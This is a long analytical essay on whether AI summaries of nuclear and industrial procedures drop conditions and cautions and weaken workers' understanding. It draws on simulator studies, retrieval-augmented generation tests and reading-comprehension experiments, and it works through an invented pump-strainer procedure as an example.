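Communication improved during the week. One supervisor stopped reading out steps and instead told the crew what was wrong, how they would deal with it and what the current goal was. He and the board operators agreed that this worked better. He was giving them a summary, which counts against any general claim that summaries weaken understanding. But he knew both the procedure and the plant, and the crew could question him immediately.

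### When the computer was wrong

Roth and O'Hara saw three cases in which the system steered a crew wrongly.

- A step allowed the crew to stop safety injection if a reading was "stable or increasing". The reading was falling slightly because the crew was cooling the plant, so the system marked the condition as unmet and sent them round the same loop twice. The shift engineer, who advises the supervisor, judged from other displays that they could stop. The crew checked again, agreed that they could restart the injection if necessary, and stopped it.
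- The plant was not allowed to cool by more than 55 degrees an hour. The system averaged the rate over the past hour, found it acceptable and indicated that the crew should release steam to cool the plant. The board operators saw that the recent rate was above 60 and advised against it. The crew agreed.
- A failed sensor led the system to recommend a procedure for a reactor that had not shut down properly. The supervisor entered it, possibly thinking he was clicking through to the next step. The crew realised the mistake when a step called for adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, and they saw no need for it.

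The first case closely resembles the step that crews in the 1994 study had to interpret on paper. A programmer who turns "stable" into a calculation has to choose a time window and a tolerance, and so makes in advance a judgement that the paper version left to the crew. The Beznau designers avoided this for some steps by having the screen highlight them without evaluating them, which left the decision to the operator.

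In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor caught the problem. The board operators and the engineer were looking at other information and knew what the procedure was meant to achieve. The instructor told the researchers that some other crews had followed the system's cooling advice, which he considered wrong, and the training manager knew of at least one crew that had failed to notice when the system was off track.

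The crews assumed the software's logic was correct and preferred to check its conclusions against the instruments rather than read its detailed steps. Several wanted less text on the screen. This method suits a control room, where the instruments provide separate evidence. A planner at a desk who asks an assistant about a procedure has no such instruments, so the main way to check the answer is to open the document.

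How well people catch mistakes also depends on how the mistakes look. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a test that made a computerized procedure's automatic checks fail. Operators without licences noticed when the procedure put a red cross beside a condition the plant had met, but not when it put a green tick beside a condition the plant had not met. A cross makes people stop and look, whereas a tick lets them carry on. An AI answer that leaves out a condition is more like the false tick.

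By contrast, a follow-up study at a plant's own simulator found that the crew checked everything, as its rules and training required. Good habits can therefore protect people from wrongly ticked steps. But Bye also cites research in which confirming the steps of a computerized procedure added to the supervisor's workload.

Earlier studies raised similar concerns. According to the NRC's review, operators in a 1988 evaluation tended to believe a computerized procedure even when it was wrong. When the software also chose the procedure, they said they thought less and acted as "switch-turners". In a 1992 flight simulation study that Degani co-wrote, pilots discussed fewer pieces of information as their electronic checklist became more automated, and those using paper checklists were less likely to shut down an engine unnecessarily.

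A link to the full text helps only if people follow it. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, drew on published research, site visits and simulator studies. They found that operators under heavy workload cut back on tasks such as searching through displays, and so missed information they might have needed. Beznau operators said that even four or five clicks to reach a graph took too long in an emergency. A busy supervisor may likewise not open the sources an AI assistant cites.

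### Software that carries out the steps

Newer systems do some of the work themselves. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Tsinghua University that matches a written step to a route through the control-room screens and then makes the clicks. The researchers tested it on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor against six graduate students, who worked through 29 steps in five scenarios. The software was significantly faster, although the researchers had offered a reward to the fastest student.

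In all 29 steps, the user had to find a reading and check whether it matched a stated value, such as a pressure of 13.86 megapascals. No step required deciding whether a rule applied, so the test provides little evidence about steps like "stable or increasing". The students made two mistakes in looking up one of the readings, and software could well prevent those. But Xiao and colleagues compared only time and did not measure what people knew about the plant after the software had found the readings for them.

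An operator who clicks through several screens to find one pressure reading may notice something else along the way. How often this happens is unknown, and losing that chance may matter little for routine checks. The software works through the visible screens instead of fetching values in the background, so an operator could still watch if there were a reason to.

### How an AI summary differs

These precedents share features that AI summaries often lack.

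| | Condensed procedure | Computerized procedure | AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fixed until the next revision | Fixed, often the paper text | New for each question |
| Who or what selects the content | Procedure writers and experienced users | Procedure writers, with fixed logic to pick the step | A search model and a language model |
| Checks before use | Experts review the text itself | Experts test the text and the logic | Developers test sample questions, but usually not the answer a worker receives |
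| Knowledge of the full version | Training normally provides it | The Beznau crews had years of practice on paper | Varies, and some users may never have opened the document |

An AI tool could have fixed wording if it displayed the official passage unchanged. It could also store expert-approved summaries, each with a revision number and a link to its source procedure. Approving summaries of a plant's most-used procedures would take work, but the number of procedures is finite.

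Workers can ask an AI tool any number of questions, and someone in an unusual situation is likely to ask one that has no approved answer. The tool could then show the full text of the procedure or generate a new answer. Generating one would be more convenient, but the worker would be relying on unchecked text in the kind of case where it is hardest to judge whether a procedure applies.

Testing a tool in advance can only partly replace expert approval of a checklist, in which a reviewer reads the same words the pilot will read. If the tool answers 95% of test questions correctly, a supervisor knows roughly how often to expect a mistake but not which answers will be wrong.

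An AI tool could also handle steps that need judgement as the Beznau designers did. When a procedure uses a word such as "stable" or "degrade", the tool could quote it and tell users that the procedure leaves the decision to them, without suggesting an answer. This would work only if the model recognised such words reliably, whereas at Beznau people had marked the steps beforehand.

A plant can require training on the full version of the procedures whatever software its staff use, and the Beznau crews recommended doing so. They wanted to keep practising with paper in case the computer failed and because working through it gave them a deeper grasp of the procedures. One said this mattered most for new operators. When the researchers switched the computers off during an exercise, all five crews moved to paper without difficulty, though the accident was simple and they were still in the first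 procedure.

Roth and O'Hara asked whether a supervisor who had never trained on paper procedures could learn their goals and logic from a screen that showed only a few steps, with the answers already worked out. They also asked whether board operators could learn them without hearing the steps read aloud. Their study could not settle either question, because every crew had extensive experience with paper procedures. The objection that short versions have always been safe has the same limitation, because most of the evidence for it comes from people who had learned the long version first.

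## What an AI summary can leave out of a procedure

Premise 4's claim about lost content is easier to test than its claim about lost effort, because anyone can compare a summary with its source and list what is missing. Judging which omissions matter is harder, because a summary is meant to leave things out.

### An invented pump procedure

The procedure below is invented and much shorter than a real one. It is for a plant with two cooling pumps, A and B, each with a strainer that catches sediment.

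*Cleaning the strainer on pump A*

- Start only if pump B is running.
- Caution: before opening the strainer cover, check that the gauge reads zero and that no water is flowing from the drain. Sediment can block the gauge's narrow pipe, so the gauge may read zero while the pump is still under pressure.

1. Switch off the motor and lock the switch.
2. Close the valves on both sides of the pump.
3. Open the drain. Exception: if the pump has carried cleaning acid since its last rinse, leave the drain closed and use the acid procedure.
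4. Open the cover, clean the strainer and close the cover.
5. Close the drain, open the valves, unlock the switch and restart the pump.

An assistant might produce this five-line summary:

1. Switch off the motor and lock the switch.
2. Close both valves.
3. Open the drain and wait until the gauge reads zero and no water is flowing.
4. Open the cover, clean the strainer and close the cover.
5. Close the drain, open the valves, unlock the switch and restart.

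Every line agrees with the source. The table compares what a worker would do in four situations by following each version.

| Situation | Full procedure | Five-line summary |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge still reads 2 bar after ten minutes | Wait | Wait |
| Pump B is out for repair | Do not start | Start |
| Pump A carried acid yesterday and nobody has rinsed it | Leave the drain closed and use the acid procedure | Open the drain |
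| The gauge reads zero, but no water came out when the drain opened | Both checks pass, but the reason for them suggests a blockage | Open the cover |

A reader of the summary can judge only the high gauge reading correctly. One line about pump B and another about acid would fix two of the other cases, but the dry drain is harder to fix. The summary includes both checks from the caution, and the pump passes both. Only the full procedure includes the reason, that sediment blocks narrow pipes, which might lead a reader to suspect that it has blocked the drain as well. An experienced mechanic might find a dry drain odd without reading anything, and someone who had read the whole procedure might still open the cover.

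### How an assistant answers from documents

The search-then-write method that NIVA and Neutron use is called retrieval-augmented generation. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, describe a system of this kind that Idaho National Laboratory built for reactor licensing documents. It works in four stages:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, in this case single pages.
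2. A model converts each passage into numbers, which the software stores in a database.
3. When someone asks a question, the model converts that too, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are most similar. In one test it picked ten pages out of 10,530.
4. A language model receives the question, the chosen passages and some general instructions, and writes an answer. It can also draw on what it learned in training.

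The pump procedure could lose something at each stage. If the software splits it just before step 1, the passage with the steps lacks the condition about pump B and the caution, and doesn't name pump A. In *SOPRAG*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a common fault in searches of industrial procedures. Splitting often separates a step from the context that governs it, leaving a passage that is ambiguous or applies only to the wrong equipment.

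At the second stage, the numbers mostly reflect a passage's main subject, so one sentence about acid on a page about strainers may hardly affect them. At the third, a worker who asks "How do I clean the strainer?" will probably get the steps rather than a line about pump B, because the steps resemble the question more. The search may also return the wrong procedure, with entry conditions for a different job.

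Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 800 procedures from four fields and had a language model write 1,000 questions an operator might ask. They compared an ordinary search by meaning with their own system, SOPRAG, which keeps each procedure whole and records the equipment, causes and steps it mentions.

| Field | Procedures | Right one ranked first, ordinary search | Right one ranked first, SOPRAG |
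|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 414 | 30% | 40% |
| Liquid cooling | 53 | 38% | 46% |
| Building management | 123 | 63% | 63% |
| Airline services | 210 | 67% | 64% |

The data-centre and liquid-cooling procedures came from real industrial sites, and both systems did worst on them. An assistant can pass several search results to the language model, so the top five matter too. Ordinary search included the right data-centre procedure in its top five 53% of the time, and SOPRAG did so 64% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, even an accurate summary would have been based on the wrong document.

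The writing stage can drop conditions even when the search succeeds. SOPRAG gives the language model an extracted chain of actions and decisions instead of the original text, and the extraction prompt limits the focus to the actual procedural steps. The chain might therefore omit a line such as "Start only if pump B is running". Lin and colleagues had another model score the answers for being step-by-step, precise, concise and clear, and SOPRAG scored between 0.98 and 1. "Precise" includes agreement with the source, but no criterion specifically covers whether the answer kept the conditions, so the five-line pump summary would probably score well.

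Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose a procedure has ten conditions, and that splitting the document, retrieving passages and writing the answer each keep any given condition 95% of the time. Each condition then reaches the answer 86% of the time, but if the losses are independent, all ten reach it in only about one answer in five. In practice, several conditions often share a passage and are lost together, so complete answers would be more common than this, and incomplete ones would be missing more conditions.

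### Measured omissions

The best measurements of what AI summaries omit come from texts other than procedures. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a summary as too broad if it turned a finding about a stated number or share of people into a claim about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

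AI summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the original abstracts. Three newer models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, did worst. Depending on the model and the prompt, the share of texts with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among their summaries than among the originals. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. Summaries of full articles that experts had written for doctors were not significantly broader than the articles. AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the experts' summaries, though this comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek.

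A procedure already consists of instructions in the present tense, so two of the three changes can hardly occur. The third, from part of a group to the whole group, was the most common and is the one that matters here. For example, a summary could shorten "pumps that have not carried acid" to "pumps".

Summaries can also misstate details. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a comparison of five models, lists mistakes in their summaries of research. A GPT model named Claude as the system closest to human writers, although the source had named GPT. A Gemini model linked a bias to the wrong kinds of score. These examples don't show how often such errors occur, but a similar error in a procedure could attach an exception to the wrong pump.

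A condition's position in the text may slightly affect whether a summary keeps it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news resembled the start of the source slightly more than the end, with average similarity scores of 0.828–0.860 against 0.820–0.840. Procedures usually put scope and precautions first, so this tendency might help preserve them. Exceptions in late steps would be slightly more likely to be left out.

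Losses can be much larger when one AI system works from another's output. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article containing 26 details and passed it through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. Over 100 runs, an average of about nine details survived, in a text of roughly 50 words. Most of the losses came in the first 20 passes. The city's name always survived, while hedges such as "likely to increase" tended to disappear after one pass. Asking for a final version for a human reader did not restore the missing details.

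A planner's assistant might summarize a procedure for a work package, and a second tool might summarize the package for a shift briefing. No plant would pass a procedure through 100 systems, but hedges disappeared so early that even two or three passes could affect wording such as "if conditions degrade". A model may be more likely to keep a caution in a procedure than a councillor's doubts in a news story, though. A plant can avoid most of the problem by having each tool work from the original document instead of the previous summary.

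### Situations outside the procedure

A worker who has only the assistant's answer also relies on the assistant to notice when the procedure does not fit. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DIAGFLOWBENCH* with 50 real maintenance troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer manufacturer, covering faults such as badly aligned conveyor belts. They removed anything that identified the company and generated 1,676 conversations from the flowcharts, in which an operator reports what they see and the model has to name the next step. In half of the conversations, the operator mentions something the flowchart does not cover. The model should then point this out, ask for clarification or refer the operator to someone else.

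The ten models named the correct next step 70–85% of the time when the operator's report matched the flowchart, and responded correctly 27–81% of the time when it did not. They rarely invented a step (2.2–8.6%). Far more often (15.7–67.4%), they gave a real step from the flowchart that the operator's report did not support, which the researchers call "forced mapping".

As with the welder's stubborn stem, checking the citation would not reveal the mistake, because the step is in the document. Models did best on unrelated questions, such as one about scheduling, and worst on symptoms of the same equipment that the flowchart didn't cover. Those symptoms sound most like the procedure, and a person would most need a warning about them. After such a mistake, the models named the correct next step only 1–9% of the time.

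The test differs from real use in several ways. A language model wrote the operators' lines, and the flowcharts came from one company. The models were given the whole procedure, so a real assistant that has to search for it could make further errors. But all ten models were much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may be better at recognizing that a procedure does not apply.

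### Better models and better instructions

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that omission is a fault of particular models and that models keep improving, and there is some support for this. Mapes and colleagues asked several systems what pressure the containments at six US plants or pairs of reactors were designed to withstand, and checked the answers against values an expert had found. The laboratory's own assistant, AiVA, based on GPT-4o, got two of six right. An OpenAI model that could spend about eight minutes researching each question got all six. But when the researchers added "in psig", the unit of pressure, to one question, they got wrong answers. These tests were done in February 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since.

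Newer or larger models have not always summarized better, however. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the newer models tended to generalize more than the older ones, and *Not too long do read* (2025) found that larger models did not necessarily write better very short summaries of scientific texts. Any model that has to fit a long procedure into five lines must also leave something out, and if the worker has not mentioned acid, it has no information that acid matters that day. A good assistant could ask whether the pump has carried acid since its last rinse, whereas a printed procedure cannot prompt a worker who has skipped that line.

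Users can also tell the assistant to keep the conditions, but a vague instruction may not be enough. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to the minimum cut the odds by 76%. More specific instructions can help. When Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote their prompt so that the model's main task was to decide whether the procedure covered the operator's report, the share of misapplied steps in the three best models fell from 16–26% to 9–12%. They doubt that a working assistant could use such a narrow prompt, because it also has other tasks.

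Software could also copy the conditions without relying on a model to keep them. In a procedure that follows DOE's guide, a program could find the sections on scope, precautions and prerequisites and print them in full above every answer. For the pump, this would restore the condition about pump B and the caution with its reason. The acid exception would still depend on the model because it sits inside a step. For a procedure this short, the result would be almost as long as the original. It would save more reading with a 40-page procedure, if the list of precautions is short.

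Plants would still need to test for missing conditions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured framework for evaluating language models in nuclear applications. Evaluators using any such framework could also count how many of a procedure's conditions, exceptions and cautions appear in the model's answer.

### The assistant as a supplier of reasons

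The strongest reply is that an assistant can give workers something the procedure never contained. For example, the technical specifications in a reactor's licence set limits and required actions, while a separate document, the bases, explains them. Mapes and colleagues describe a rule about the water needed to cool a reactor after shutdown. The standard bases include a figure connected with this rule, 102% of the reactor's rated power, that apparently isn't in the specifications. An engineer deciding whether the rule still fits after the plant raises its power would need that figure, and could reread the rule without finding it.

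An assistant that searches both documents could supply it in seconds. In one test, Idaho's system had to confirm the purpose of a limit on how unevenly power may spread across the reactor core. It found the right passage in the bases and answered correctly that the limit keeps the power distribution consistent with the safety analyses. The researchers wrote the question from that passage, so the search was easy, but the answer did include a reason that is not in the limit itself.

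Mapes's (2025) slides on the same project, *Use of AI for Interpreting Technical Specifications for Power Uprates*, give an expert's verdict on this answer and five others.

| Question | Answer | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit on uneven power keep the core consistent with the safety analyses? | Yes | Correct |
| What pressure is the containment designed for? | 55 psi, from the wrong document | Wrong, as the figure is 54 |
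| The same question, typed as keywords | 54 psi, citing a table | Right figure, but the table does not contain it |
| Does the containment spray keep pressure below the design limit? | Yes | Correct, but the retrieved text was irrelevant |
| Does the spray raise or lower pressure in two kinds of accident? | It lowers it | Correct, but the answer expanded the abbreviation for a steam-pipe break as "minor stationary leak" |
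| What does that abbreviation mean? | "I don't know" | A reasonable refusal, because the retrieved text was irrelevant |

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases do not give an error rate. The fourth case is the most worrying for anyone who wants an assistant to explain rules. The system found nothing useful and answered from its training. The answer happened to be right, but a reason produced this way could also be plausible and wrong. For example, an assistant might explain that the pump procedure requires the water to stop flowing so that nobody slips on a wet floor. Someone who believed this would take a dry drain as a good sign.

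Idaho's assistant also produced false justifications. Mapes and colleagues had it draft a section of an application to raise a plant's power, and an expert found the wording mostly acceptable. But the draft referred to updated load calculations that nobody had performed and gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F. Even with access to the plant's documents, the assistant still got the temperature wrong and described a review that had not taken place.

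The reason an assistant gives is therefore only as good as the document it comes from, and a plant that wants its assistant to explain rules has to let it search the bases. Many workers don't have that access now. Where the reasons are recorded in a procedure history file, a worker with a good assistant could learn more about why a limit exists than a colleague who had read the procedure ten times. So the content half of premise 4 often fails when applied to reasons. It holds up better for conditions, which the full procedure includes and a short answer may leave out.

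Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked AiVA three times, in different words, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy common in reactors. It answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, without mentioning temperature. These figures are right at room temperature, but at 2,000°F the stiffness is only 125.5 gigapascals. When the researchers then asked for the most important factor in determining the stiffness, AiVA immediately named temperature. They could ask this without knowing that temperature mattered, but they had to think to ask what the answer depended on.

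## What readers of AI summaries understand and remember

Even if an AI summary keeps every condition and exception, its readers may learn less than people who worked through the procedure, because the software selected and connected the information for them. This is the part of premise 4 about effort, and it depends on premise 3, that people gain and keep understanding partly by working with the full text.

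Experimenters can test readers in three ways, and a person can do well on one test and badly on another. For the invented pump procedure, the tests would be:

- recall, or repeating what the text said: which pump has to be running before work starts?
- comprehension, or drawing conclusions that the text supports: why does the caution ask for two checks instead of one?
- transfer, or using what they learned in a case that differs from the one in which they learned it: what might a dry drain mean on a different tank that also collects sediment?

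Judging whether a rule applies is a kind of transfer. Most experiments on AI summaries and AI help test something easier, and only one of those below included a test that its authors called transfer.

### Remembering facts

The clearest result in favour of AI summaries comes from *Generating the Past* (2025), which reports two experiments on learning history. In the first, 193 Americans read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, written either by ChatGPT or by experts for a University of Washington blog. In the second, about 1,900 participants who resembled the US population read about the strike and the student protests of 1968. They read either text written by ChatGPT or Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited to the same length.

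In both experiments, people who read ChatGPT's texts answered more factual questions correctly than people who read the human-written ones. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.48, meaning that the average reader of the AI text did better than roughly 68% of those who read the human one. Cohen's d, which differs from the d′ in the earlier signal detection example, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, and both readers with little education and those with more benefited.

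Both texts were short, so the experiments compared two summaries, not a summary with a full document. ChatGPT's summaries seem to have done better because they were clearer and used shorter sentences. ChatGPT also had an advantage in the first experiment, because the researchers gave it the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the second, they used only questions that readers could answer from any version of the text.

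Summaries may still help when a procedure is badly written, because a worker will probably remember a clear sentence about a pump better than a muddled paragraph. But the tests covered only what the text stated, and did not check whether readers could recognise a case it fails to cover.

### Understanding a passage

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, compared a summary with the text it replaced. They analysed results from 195 Americans aged 18 to 22, who each worked through five passages from practice papers for the ACT, a college admission test. Participants read one passage without any AI and saw only a GPT-4 summary of another. The other three came with an expandable outline, a chatbot that answered questions, or a chatbot that discussed the passage by asking questions. After each passage, participants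 answered ten multiple-choice questions without the text in front of them.

The researchers divided people by their score on the passage they read without AI. With the summary, the stronger group fell from 82.5% to 66.5% (d = 0.83), and the weaker group rose from 44.9% to 55.4% (d = 0.45). Regression to the mean probably exaggerates both changes. People who guessed well on the passage without AI were more likely to land in the stronger group, and they would tend to score lower on the next passage whatever they read. The weaker group would likewise tend to score higher. This may partly explain why all four tools appeared to help weak readers and harm strong ones.

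Etkin and colleagues also grouped people by their admission test scores from up to five years earlier, which avoids this problem. The last row below is an average of the three groups, weighted by size.

| Earlier admission test | People | No AI | Summary only | Outline | Chatbot that answers | Chatbot that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 71 | 76.5% | 67.6% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 72.1% |
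| Lower scores | 71 | 66.2% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Did not take it | 53 | 62.1% | 56.8% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Everyone | 195 | 68.8% | 62.4% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.4% |

Strong readers scored about nine points lower with the summary (d = 0.35). The other two groups each scored about five points lower, but drops of that size could be due to chance. The weak readers' gain disappeared. With the three tools that kept the whole passage available, the overall average stayed about the same or rose slightly. So the harm came from reading the summary instead of the passage, not from using AI as such.

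This result supports premise 3 but doesn't isolate the effect of effort. The questions came from the original test, and Etkin and colleagues think the summaries left out detail and nuance that readers needed. A longer summary might have closed some of the gap.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, found a gain instead, but they made a different comparison. Fifty people without medical training read three plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by experts. For each of three other reviews, they then had to ask a chatbot at least three questions about the research abstract before GPT-5.2 wrote a summary based on the conversation. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the interactive summaries and 9.03 with the experts' ones, a moderate effect of about 0.38 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores. Twenty-seven people did better with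 the AI and 13 did worse.

Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have liked the task more. The AI summaries also differed in length and style. The most interesting difference is that readers had to think of questions before they got a summary, so they may have gained from the extra work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and others in which people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, which fits the idea that the conversation helped more than having an AI write the summary.

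Readers also rated the interactive summaries higher on all nine qualities the researchers asked about, including simplicity and how well the text suited their level of knowledge. These ratings were almost unrelated to how much readers understood (no correlation was above 0.08). So if a supervisor finds an assistant's answer clear, that is little evidence that they understood it.

Bai (2026), in *Generative AI summarization tools and deep reading comprehension among Chinese university students*, compared students' usual reliance on AI summaries with their reading comprehension. The study tested 608 students on two full passages of over 1,000 words each, with open-ended questions that required them to draw inferences and weigh claims. Students who said they relied more on AI summaries tended to score lower (r = −0.24). The link is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores, and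 poor comprehension may lead to reliance on summaries, since students who find long texts hard have more reason to ask for them.

### When the facts are the same

To test the effect of effort alone, researchers have to give both groups the same information. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun did this in part of *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), a paper with seven experiments and 10,462 participants.

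*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the topic with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice. In the second, 1,979 people could type only one query, and everyone received the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. In the third, both groups used Google, one through ordinary links and the other through its AI Overview, and wrote advice about healthier living. In the fourth, people rated that advice.

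People who read summaries consistently spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more alike, and readers were less likely to adopt it. Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four people opened a link in a version of the study with about 800 people. Readers could also leave the citations in NIVA's answers unopened, although an engineer who has to sign the result has more reason to open them than someone giving a friend gardening tips.

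This is the best evidence for the effort half of premise 4, because the second experiment held the facts constant and still found a difference. It is weaker evidence about what people knew, because Melumad and Yun relied on participants' own reports, human judges and software that analysed the advice, not on a knowledge test. Participants also earned the same regardless of how good their advice was. Some of the qualities that count in favour of web search, such as originality, are not advantages in instructions for isolating a pump.

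Melumad and Yun are concerned with the effort of finding several sources and putting them together. An engineer who compares regulatory guides, research reports and records of past events does this kind of work, and NIVA could take over much of it. A technician with one official procedure does not, and finding that document faster probably does not reduce understanding. The experiments also suggest that a supervisor who has read only a summary may give a crew a shorter and less convincing briefing, since briefing is a form of giving advice.

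### After the assistant is gone

Premise 3 covers keeping understanding as well as gaining it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people get used to help and then lose it, in three trials with 1,222 Americans. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. The control groups worked on all the problems alone.

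| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by people who never had it | Effect size (d) | Skipped problems, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but in the AI group even people who could not do fractions passed this test by copying the answers. In the second trial they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the effect fell by more than half. The difference in skipped problems was then small enough that it could be due to chance.

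In the reading trial, skipping could account for up to seven points of the 13-point gap between the groups, so some of the loss may have been in patience rather than ability. That would still matter for oversight, because a supervisor who no longer has the patience to open a 40-page procedure cannot check whether it fits the situation, even if they once knew it well.

Results differed by how people used the AI. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap, although they had scored about the same on the test beforehand.

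The AI in these trials answered questions and did not summarize documents. The trials lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Liu and colleagues describe earlier evidence as mostly correlational or from small samples, and they count a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, on people learning a programming tool, among the small-sample studies. They also cite a larger trial in which school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version that guided the students instead of solving the problems reduced the harm.

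Many studies of AI in education find gains. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on how people should use language models, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits for achievement. The closest to hazardous work is *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, which pooled randomized trials. In 12 of them, with 955 students, personalized learning aids built on language models raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations. The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low, and the trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain. The trials also tested software made for teaching, whereas staff usually turn to a plant's search assistant because they want an answer and don't have time to study.

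### Applying a rule to a new case

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people can judge when a rule applies. The participants were 96 students at a vocational college in China, in fields such as manufacturing, commerce and logistics. They took on a professional role, received conflicting or incomplete information, and had 20 minutes to find out what the rules for after-sales service in online shopping required and propose a solution. They then had ten minutes for a similar problem with a different topic, different conflicts in the evidence and different constraints.

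One group of 32 could use only ChatGPT, another only web search, and a third both. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the new problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Share of viewing time spent on information about sources | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Students who copied AI output directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
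| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Minutes spent on both problems | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |

The students with both tools did significantly better on the new problem than either other group. The nearly five-point gap between ChatGPT alone and web search alone was not statistically significant in groups this small. The students with only ChatGPT trusted their work most and checked it least.

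The scoring favoured groups with web access, because it counted the quality of students' sources and the ChatGPT group could not open outside pages. Ma and colleagues also told everyone to check their claims, so students may have checked more than they would in everyday use. Most importantly, each group kept its tools for the second problem, so the scores measure how well people handle a new case with an assistant at hand rather than what they have learned.

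That may be the right thing to measure for a planner who always has the assistant open, but someone standing beside a pump without a screen has to rely on what they already know. The students in both problems also knew that they had to work out how the rules applied, while workers often have to notice that need for themselves.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the summaries replaced different things. ChatGPT's history texts replaced other short texts and had the advantage of clear writing. In the ACT experiment, the summary replaced a passage containing details needed to answer the questions. Melumad and Yun's summaries replaced a search that readers would otherwise have done. None of these experiments compared a summary with relying on memory or asking a colleague, as a busy technician might do without an assistant. An accurate summary could easily be better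 than a vague memory, just as checklists were for surgical teams.

The tests differed too. Readers of a clear five-line summary that kept the condition about pump B might do better than readers of the full procedure when asked which pump must be running, but worse when asked what to do about a dry drain. A company that asked its staff only the first kind of question could conclude that its assistant was improving their knowledge. It would be right about recall, but would miss that staff had become less able to apply the procedure to new situations.

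Finally, strong readers get more from a long text. They seem to have learned things from the ACT passages that the summaries left out, while weaker readers got less from the passages and so had less to lose. Motivation may work in a similar way. In Bai's data, students who relied on summaries also reported thinking less about what they read, but this link was weaker among those who enjoyed reading.

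### From students to trained operators

None of these experiments tested whether operators, technicians or clinicians who had read an AI summary of a procedure could tell when the rule applied. The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers who read about strikes, gardens and medical research. The closest evidence on experienced professionals is a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which Liu and colleagues cite on AI and the loss of skill. That study was observational and concerned AI used during an examination, not for reading.

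The finding that strong readers lose the most from summaries probably does not apply to experienced operators. The strong readers in the ACT experiment were good at getting information from a text they had never seen. An operator who has practised a procedure for ten years already knows most of what it contains, and reads the summary as a reminder. Rereading the full text would probably add little.

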